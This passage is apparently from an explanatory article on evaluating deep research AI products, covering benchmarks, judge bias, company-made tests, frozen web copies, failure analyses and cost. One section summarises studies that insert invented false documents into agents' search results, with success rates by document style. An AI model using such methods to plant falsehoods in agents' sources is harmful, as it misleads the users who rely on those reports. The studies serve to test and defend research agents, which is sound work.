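| The original benchmarks' methods | 21 | 16 | 6 | 36.1% |

Comparing reports made improvements much easier to spot, but CompareDR still missed more than half of the reports that had become worse. The top two rows are the fairest comparison, because both used a DeepSeek model as judge, while RACE used GPT-5.5. All the percentages are somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues chose each method's threshold for a tie using the same 119 reports. The rewrites kept the facts and changed mainly the analysis, structure and caveats, so this test can't show whether CompareDR would notice a wrong number.

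### Why did checking sources make no difference?

CompareDR checks sources only for claims that could change the judge's verdict. For example, when asked about removing alcohol from wine, Gemini described one machine but cited a study of a different process. After the check, the judge lowered Gemini's score on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3.

But when Wu and colleagues removed the results of these checks from the scoring, agreement with the human reader stayed at 69 of 80.

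Source errors may have barely affected the reader's preferences. Someone comparing two congestion reports would have to click the link behind Stockholm's 20% to notice that it opens the wrong page, and Wu and colleagues didn't record how long the reader spent on each pair. The reader and the AI judge also agreed less often about evidence (59%) than about any other quality.

Or 80 pairs may be too few to show a small gain. The 95% confidence interval around the 86% runs from 77.5% to 93.75%, so a gain of two or three pairs would be indistinguishable from chance.

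The scoring formula also limits how much source checks can affect the result. A request has between two and three single-report evidence criteria on average, and lowering one of them from 4 to 3 takes only about 1.4 points off the report's total, which can't change the winner when the totals are ten points apart. So the result is weak evidence against source checks, and a preference test of this size might never show that they help.

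### Why does Gemini do so much better in another study?

In the QUEST paper, Xie and colleagues had four people rank reports from four systems on the 100 requests in DeepResearch Bench. The readers didn't know which system had written each report. They considered readability, insight, comprehensiveness and instruction following together.

| System | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort) | 1.83 |
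| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

Tongyi was nearly always last. If the other three had been equally good, each would have had an average rank of 2.07, so Gemini was about average among them. Assuming that QUEST and Tongyi did as well against OpenAI as against Gemini, OpenAI's report beat Gemini's only about 63% of the time. In CompareDR, Gemini is 32 points behind OpenAI.

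Meituan's own tests help to narrow down the cause. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* compares the same four products on three public benchmarks and an in-house one. Here are those results with CompareDR's added:

| Test | ChatGPT | LongCat | Claude | Gemini | Gemini behind ChatGPT by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.95 | 55.25 | 53.43 | 50.21 | 4.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 47.16 | 51.35 | 48.18 | 46.72 | 0.4 |
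| ResearchRubrics | 74.21 | 79.83 | 72.91 | 64.92 | 9.3 |
| Meituan's in-house test | 76.59 | 76.04 | 61.42 | 42.49 | 34.1 |
| CompareDR | 83.08 | 82.62 | 66.93 | 51.22 | 31.9 |

ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.6 Sol in the first four tests and GPT-6 in CompareDR, while Gemini ran on 3.7 Flash in all five. The newer ChatGPT model can't be the main reason for the gap in CompareDR, because the gap was just as large in the in-house test, which didn't use it. The effort setting might be part of the reason, since Meituan ran GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort and Xie and colleagues ran it at medium.

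The choice of requests doesn't explain much either. More than half of CompareDR's requests come from DeepResearch Bench II, where the two products almost tied under that benchmark's own rubrics.

Changing CompareDR's weights wouldn't put Gemini ahead of ChatGPT, because Gemini is more than 11 points behind on every quality. Xie and colleagues didn't ask their readers about evidence, but leaving evidence out of CompareDR would only reduce ChatGPT's lead from 32 points to 28.

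The scale matters more. A report that is slightly worse than every rival gets 25 out of 100 in CompareDR's comparisons, so a small but consistent weakness looks large. An ordinary rubric would give that report and its rivals credit for most of the same facts. The in-house test seems to work the same way as CompareDR, since its four analysis scores also average exactly 50. The two large gaps are therefore not independent evidence.

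But Xie and colleagues' readers also compared reports, and they often preferred Gemini's. Some of the disagreement must come from the effort setting or from a difference between human readers and AI judges. Bias toward the judge's own maker is a less likely cause. Wu and colleagues had two other models judge ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and LongCat on 20 of the requests. DeepSeek's model ranked them in the same order as GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked LongCat first instead, and the published correlations imply that it still ranked Google's own product last.

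ChatGPT is ahead of Gemini in all six of these comparisons, so we can be fairly confident in that order for autumn 2026, though the size of the lead is uncertain.

### The products and the web keep changing

Gemini was ahead of OpenAI earlier in the year. In *DRACO*, Google's agent for developers scored 59.0% and OpenAI's deep research scored 52.1%. However, the Google agent dated from December 2025 and the OpenAI model from June 2025. The Google agent also used a Gemini Pro model in *DRACO*, while the later tests used a Flash model.

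Old versions of the products also become unavailable. Xie and colleagues had to use the current products in their human ranking because the interfaces no longer offered older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers can now compare a product's 2025 reports with its new ones only if someone saved the old reports.

DeepResearch Bench did save some, and they show that two products have developed differently. On the benchmark's leaderboard, re-marked by GPT-5.5, OpenAI's 2025 product scores 47.84 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro version of Google's product scores 49.98. In Meituan's test with the same judge, ChatGPT had risen to 54.95, while Gemini was almost unchanged at 50.21. Google's move to a lighter model may have cancelled out its other improvements.

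Re-running a test may not reproduce its result. According to *LongSearchEval* (2026), revisions to the models behind a benchmark can change its results, and cited pages may change, redirect, vanish or start blocking visitors. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites an evaluation in which many failures came from blocked or slow pages instead of weak models. Xie and colleagues tried to reproduce Alibaba's published search scores for Qwen3.5 and consistently got lower ones, even though they copied the company's method for managing the context window and its format for tool calls. They suspect the gap comes from unpublished details, such as the prompts and the handling of blocked sites.

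Keeping a ranking current also takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues used 688 million tokens to judge the nine systems, not counting the writing of the reports. They estimate that comparing a new system with two rivals per request instead of six would cut the tokens needed to add it by 64%, with an average error of 0.3 points. But with only two rivals, Claude got its correct rank just 74% of the time and LongCat 78%, because their scores in the earlier set were less than half a point apart.

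### Many of the judges have a product in the race

Perplexity's product ranked first on DRACO, a benchmark Perplexity made. Google's agent got more questions fully right than GPT-5 on Google's own DeepSearchQA, and the Allen Institute's research system ranked first on the institute's ScholarQA-CS2. CompareDR comes partly from Meituan, and its first four authors also worked on LongCat.

A company's test can favor its own product without any cheating, because the company chooses the requests and the rivals' versions and settings, and it knows its own product best. In DRACO, Perplexity compared its live product, running on a model released days earlier (Claude Opus 4.6), with rivals' developer versions that were two to eight months old. Anthropic offered no developer version of its Research feature, so Perplexity tested Claude with ordinary search tools.

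The scores also depend on which requests a test includes. Perplexity led the next-best rival by 21.6 points in finance but only 1.6 in law, so a test with more legal questions would have shown a much smaller gap. The choice of judge matters too. Perplexity came first with all three judges that its researchers tried, but the order below it changed. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked behind OpenAI's o3 when Gemini 3 Pro judged, and ahead of it when GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

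Meituan's results are harder to dismiss as self-promotion because LongCat came second in both tests that Meituan designed. Its first places are all on public benchmarks, but those results have problems too. The LongCat team left missing reports out of the averages, and Claude's ResearchRubrics total came from an outside source that gave no scores for individual tasks. DeepResearch Bench's official leaderboard also listed two little-known systems, ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch and cellcog-max, with higher scores than LongCat's.

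A result that goes against its maker's interest deserves more trust. Meituan's CompareDR ranks ChatGPT first, ahead of Meituan's own LongCat, and Xie and colleagues reported that readers preferred two commercial products to the system the team had built.

### Testing on a frozen copy of the web

Researchers can remove one source of variation by using a fixed collection of pages, as BrowseComp-Plus does for short-answer questions. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) does the same for report writing. It offers two collections, one of about 87 million English pages from 2022 and one of more than 180 million pages from the end of 2024. One tool searches them, and another returns the stored text of a page, so a citation still works after the original page has changed.

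The test used 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs. For each question, a model listed the key points in the pages that people had clicked on, and a report's score is the percentage of those points it covers. Each open system ran once with its usual commercial search service and once with a frozen set of web pages from 2022.

| System | Commercial search | Frozen pages |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's deep research | 72.5 | Not tested |
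| GPT Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Hugging Face's open deep research | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The ranking barely changed, which is encouraging. The higher scores with frozen pages probably don't reflect better search, because the key points came from pages in the same collection. The search engine mattered much more on single questions, where a system's citation score with one engine barely predicted its score with the other. Two systems with different engines can therefore differ in citation quality for reasons unrelated to their models.

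Scores on a frozen collection are comparable only when everyone uses the same collection in the same way. *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which describes a similar environment built from Wikipedia, lists other settings that can affect a result and publishes its value for each. These include the date of the copy, how the software splits up the pages, and how it shows them to the model.

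Even with the pages fixed, the model may still change between runs. Commercial products can't be tested in this environment because they come with their own search engines, so Perplexity has no score in the last column. Developers can use the environment to help choose between open systems, but not to measure how far Gemini is behind ChatGPT.

The newer collection also ends a few weeks before New York's congestion charge began in January 2025, so no system in this environment could find out how the city's traffic changed afterward.

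## What do current evaluations leave out?

Nearly all the scores so far each measure a single finished report. They don't show what the system does when there is no answer to find, or whether it can change one paragraph without damaging the rest. Researchers have started to test both, mostly on small or deliberately difficult sets of questions.

### Mistakes on the way to the report

A mistake early in the research can be invisible in the report. Suppose the agent wrongly notes that New York's congestion charge covers all of Manhattan, and so searches for traffic figures for the whole island. Every sentence in the report may match its source, but the report will be missing the traffic figure the official needs for the charging zone.

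Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for such mistakes in five commercial products and an open-source system from Salesforce. They reconstructed each run from the web page that a user sees, then split it into single claims and planned steps. Their categories partly overlap with the error types that Yu and colleagues used:

| Failure | Congestion example |
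|---|---|
| Grounding: no retrieved page supports the claim, or it cites the wrong one | New York's traffic fell 12% |
| Noise: the agent retrieves useful evidence and ignores it | The city report on Stockholm's trial goes unused |
| Intent: the plan drops or distorts part of the request | The agent never searches for London |
| Propagation: a later step builds on an earlier false claim | The agent searches for causes of the 12% fall |

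The test set contains the 75 questions on which two other agents had done worst and 25 with no answer, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. About 22% of the claims from Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity failed the grounding check. Two-thirds of OpenAI's failed claims had no support in any retrieved page. More than half of Perplexity's had support in a page other than the one cited, so correcting the link would fix them.

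Zhan and colleagues also report that errors cascade. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. This figure is weaker evidence of cascading than it seems, because an early error has more time to spread. The software also links two claims when one implies the other, so it can count a repeated false claim as a cascade. Planned steps that built on a false claim were under 2% of the total for every system with a visible plan.

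The finding on ignored evidence is more useful. The systems ignored 84% of the small groups of highly relevant passages and 74% of the large ones, so they seem to favour facts that many pages repeat. They could easily ignore the only page about Stockholm's off year and use a dozen news stories about New York instead.

### When there is nothing to find

Zhan and colleagues made their 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail, such as a date, so that nothing fits. They ran these and 25 answerable ones twice each, and counted a question as correct if either run was. The published percentages imply these counts:

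| System | Answerable, correct | Answerable, "no answer" | Unanswerable, "no answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Salesforce's system had the best overall score, 40%, without answering any questions. A program that always replied "no answer" would have scored 50%. The researchers conclude that only OpenAI's and Perplexity's systems could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but Perplexity's gave up more often on the answerable ones.

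Giving up on an answerable question isn't necessarily a fault, since these questions were very hard and an agent that finds nothing should say so. The scoring counts that admission the same as an invented answer, though a reader would much prefer the admission. Judged by that preference, Gemini and Grok did worst, because they gave wrong answers to roughly 40 of the 50 questions.

Reports need finer distinctions than "answer" and "no answer". DeepTRACE, the 2025 citation audit, counted one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions, but those are only the extreme cases. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) labels whether a set of medical abstracts is compatible, apparently in conflict, substantively in conflict, or insufficient to answer the question. Two specialists agreed about 88% of the time on each of three checks of the labels and answers. So people can often agree on how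 settled the evidence is, at least when given four short abstracts, though the task is harder for an agent that has to find the studies first.

### False and weak sources

The web also contains pages that confidently state false claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents endorse such claims. They invented a false conclusion for each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, generated documents that supported it, and inserted them into the search results of two open-source research systems, each running on three different models. They counted a system as misled only if its report endorsed the false conclusion.

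One false document was enough to mislead 54.7% of reports. Without any, the rate was zero, as expected for invented conclusions. With three documents, the rate depended on what they looked like:

| Style of the false documents | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

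The Gemini figures probably overstate the danger from the open web. The researchers couldn't change Google's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. A product has some reason to rely on files that its user provides.

Each of these documents was used only if five models with web search had all recognised it as false when asked to check it. The agents therefore often failed to make a check that a model could have made, though this selection means the result doesn't show that models catch most falsehoods. Telling one of the systems to verify important claims reduced its rate from 60–76% to 37–57%.

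The correct answer is also available in *DRNOISE*, where each question can be answered from ordinary records, such as certificates and delivery logs, but one added document states a wrong answer outright. With that document added, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%. The agents often retrieved the truthful records and still went with the direct statement. On the real web, trusting a direct statement is frequently sensible, because a published summary may be better than an agent's own reconstruction. But it would be a mistake in the congestion report if a newspaper's 10% figure disagreed with the city's own counts.

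Few bad sources contain planted lies. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compares AI-written articles with Wikipedia's better ones. LangChain's research system, running on GPT-4.1, had a conflict rate of 2.94% with its own cited pages but 24.69% with Wikipedia. A citation check would have rated it highly. One likely reason for the conflicts with Wikipedia is reliance on summaries and social media, which Azime and colleagues saw in the products they tested.

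*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, neutrality, freshness and whether the author is identifiable. It tested search engines and ordinary models with web search. GPT-5 cited the best pages overall, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro did worst on neutrality. One of the researchers works for the company that owns the search engine that came third. An AI judge gave the scores, and on freshness it was off by 0.91 points compared with two students who had marked 45 pages.

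Few benchmarks show graders how reliable their answer keys are. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) does, by recording how authoritative the sources behind its reference answers are and whether independent sources agree. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that traces the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source.

### Does the conclusion follow?

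A report can cite good sources and still argue badly. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators compare pairs of reports on eight aspects of logic. These include whether the report takes a clear position, whether its parts contradict each other, whether it explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion, and whether it limits its claims properly. In the congestion report, "Stockholm's traffic fell 20%, so New York should copy its charge" would fail on explanation, because it doesn't say why Stockholm's result is a reason for New York to do the same.

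Two annotators agreed on the better report 70% of the time without guidance, 79% with general definitions of the eight aspects, and 82% with a checklist written for the particular pair. Logic is therefore less a matter of taste than it might seem. Some of the gain may be artificial, because Claude wrote the checklists after reading both reports, and they directed the annotators to particular passages. Surprisingly, the annotators agreed least about internal contradictions, which sound like the most objective item. Perhaps few reports had any, which would leave little to compare.

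AI judges were less dependable. On questions from existing deep research benchmarks, 16 general models matched the human verdict on 43% to 74% of pairs, counting only pairs where they matched it in both orders. Padding a report fooled them most reliably. OpenAI's o3 often missed a deleted step in the reasoning, and the researchers suspect that it filled in the gap itself. A stronger reasoner may therefore be a worse judge of whether a reader can follow the argument. *RubricAtlas* (2026) similarly found that verdicts on flaws in an argument were less consistent than verdicts on whether content was present.

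*HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps between evidence and conclusion. Each of its 2,000 questions comes with a graph that links pieces of evidence to intermediate claims, and those claims to the answer. A report gets up to 20 points each for general quality, finding the evidence, citing it, building the claims and answering the question. If it fails at the citation stage, it also gets nothing for the claims or the answer.

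The best system, Grok 4.5 with up to three rounds of searching, got these marks on the Wikipedia questions:

| Stage | Points out of 20 |
|---|---|
| General quality | 19.0 |
| Finding the evidence | 9.9 |
| Citing it | 9.2 |
| Building the claims | 5.4 |
| Answering | 2.9 |

General quality scores barely help in choosing between systems here, since all 16 models scored between 18.0 and 19.5 in the same test. At most 11.5% of reports got far enough to have their answer marked, so no system could have averaged more than 2.3 points for its answers over the whole benchmark. A report that reached the right answer from other evidence would get zero. The low answer score mostly reflects how rarely reports followed the expected route, so it is a poor measure of how often their answers were wrong.

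### Asking for a change

A city official who gets a decent report will probably ask for an addition, such as a paragraph on lorries. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested five research agents, including developer versions from OpenAI and Perplexity, on such requests. In each one, an AI model playing the user asked for one point that the first report had missed.

The agents made the requested change 90% to 94% of the time, but 24% to 39% of the points covered in the first version got a lower mark afterwards. In the congestion report, the revision might add the lorries but drop Stockholm's trial. Even requests that concerned only the format lowered the marks on 14% to 28% of the earlier points. Some of these losses are probably noise, because an AI judge marked each version separately and a drop from full to half credit counted as a loss.

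When the user asked only for the report to be reconsidered and revised, Perplexity's agent also returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. After three rounds of requests, it satisfied only 66% of everything the user had asked for.

Giving the edits to a separate model cut the losses for OpenAI's agent from 30% to 11%, but its citations got even worse. A simpler remedy is to request all the edits in one message, because the agents did less damage when requests were combined. Keeping the first version would also be wise.

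### What the reader wants it for

A report can answer the request and still be wrong for the person who made it. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth, and six of the 12 resulting reports named a winner. All four of those from the OpenAI agent chose Microsoft because its growth was steadier or less risky, and both from the Anthropic agent chose Alphabet because it was growing faster.

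Neither choice is a mistake, and all six reports could pass a fact-check. But an investor close to retirement would want a different report from one with forty years to wait. Similarly, the "most successful" congestion charge could be the one that cut traffic most or the one that raised the most money. No agent in the study asked what the user meant. The study covers only one question on one day, and its agents weren't the commercial products, some of which do ask questions first.

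Telling the system more about the user may not change the research much. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one fact about the user at a time and found that the final recommendations differed more clearly than the searches did. A recommendation that looks personal may therefore rest on much the same evidence as everyone else's.

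*Personalized Deep Research* (2026) includes the user's own information in its test. Products such as Gemini's and Perplexity's scored highest on general content but couldn't use that information. Products that can read a user's connected drive may do better now.

### How cheaply can a reader check it?

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose judging research agents by how easily someone else can audit each claim. Their argument is that writing reports has become cheap, so checking them is now the expensive part. A system passes if checking takes much less effort than producing the research did. They suggest four measures:

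- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source through recorded steps.
- **Provenance soundness** is another name for citation precision.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between the agent's sources that the report mentions.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The following example illustrates the measures but doesn't test any product. It compares two invented reports on congestion charges. The short report gives only three figures (18% for London, 20% for Stockholm and 10% for New York), and its agent never found the drivers' association's figure of 3%. The full report adds that figure and the rebound in Stockholm, and concludes from two sources that Stockholm has the best evidence. The example assumes that each fact takes one minute to check and the conclusion takes seven.

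| Measure | Short report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | 3/3 | 6/6 |
| Provenance soundness | 3/3 | 5/7 |
| Contradiction transparency | No conflicts to mention | 1/1 |
| Audit effort | 1 minute per claim | 2 minutes per claim |

The short report is easier to audit, but it is the one that could mislead the official, because it leaves out Stockholm's trial. None of the four measures penalises that omission. Yu and colleagues argue that a good report must be grounded, consistent across sources and complete at the same time. Auditing the claims a report makes can't show whether it is complete.

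The full report scores lower on soundness because neither source supports its conclusion alone. The conclusion also takes longer to check because it combines sources. An agent could even improve its contradiction score by reading less, since the measure counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim, which would further lower the scores of reports that combine sources.

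Audit effort is still worth measuring, because readers have to spend time checking a report whatever its other strengths. Evaluations also need a separate test of whether the report includes the important points.

### Time and money

Most leaderboards in this field rank reports by quality alone, so a system that costs ten times as much as another can rank above it by half a point. Shao and colleagues did publish prices next to their scores, and the huge price gap between DR Tulu and OpenAI's product makes a lead of a few points less impressive.

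For a professional reader, the time spent checking a report usually costs more than the report itself. By Google's estimates, a Deep Research Max report costs about $3 more than a standard one. If the official's time is worth $60 an hour, Max must save three minutes of checking to cover the difference. But it could just as easily add three minutes, since Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate as agents searched more. Finding out would require timing readers as they check reports from both versions.
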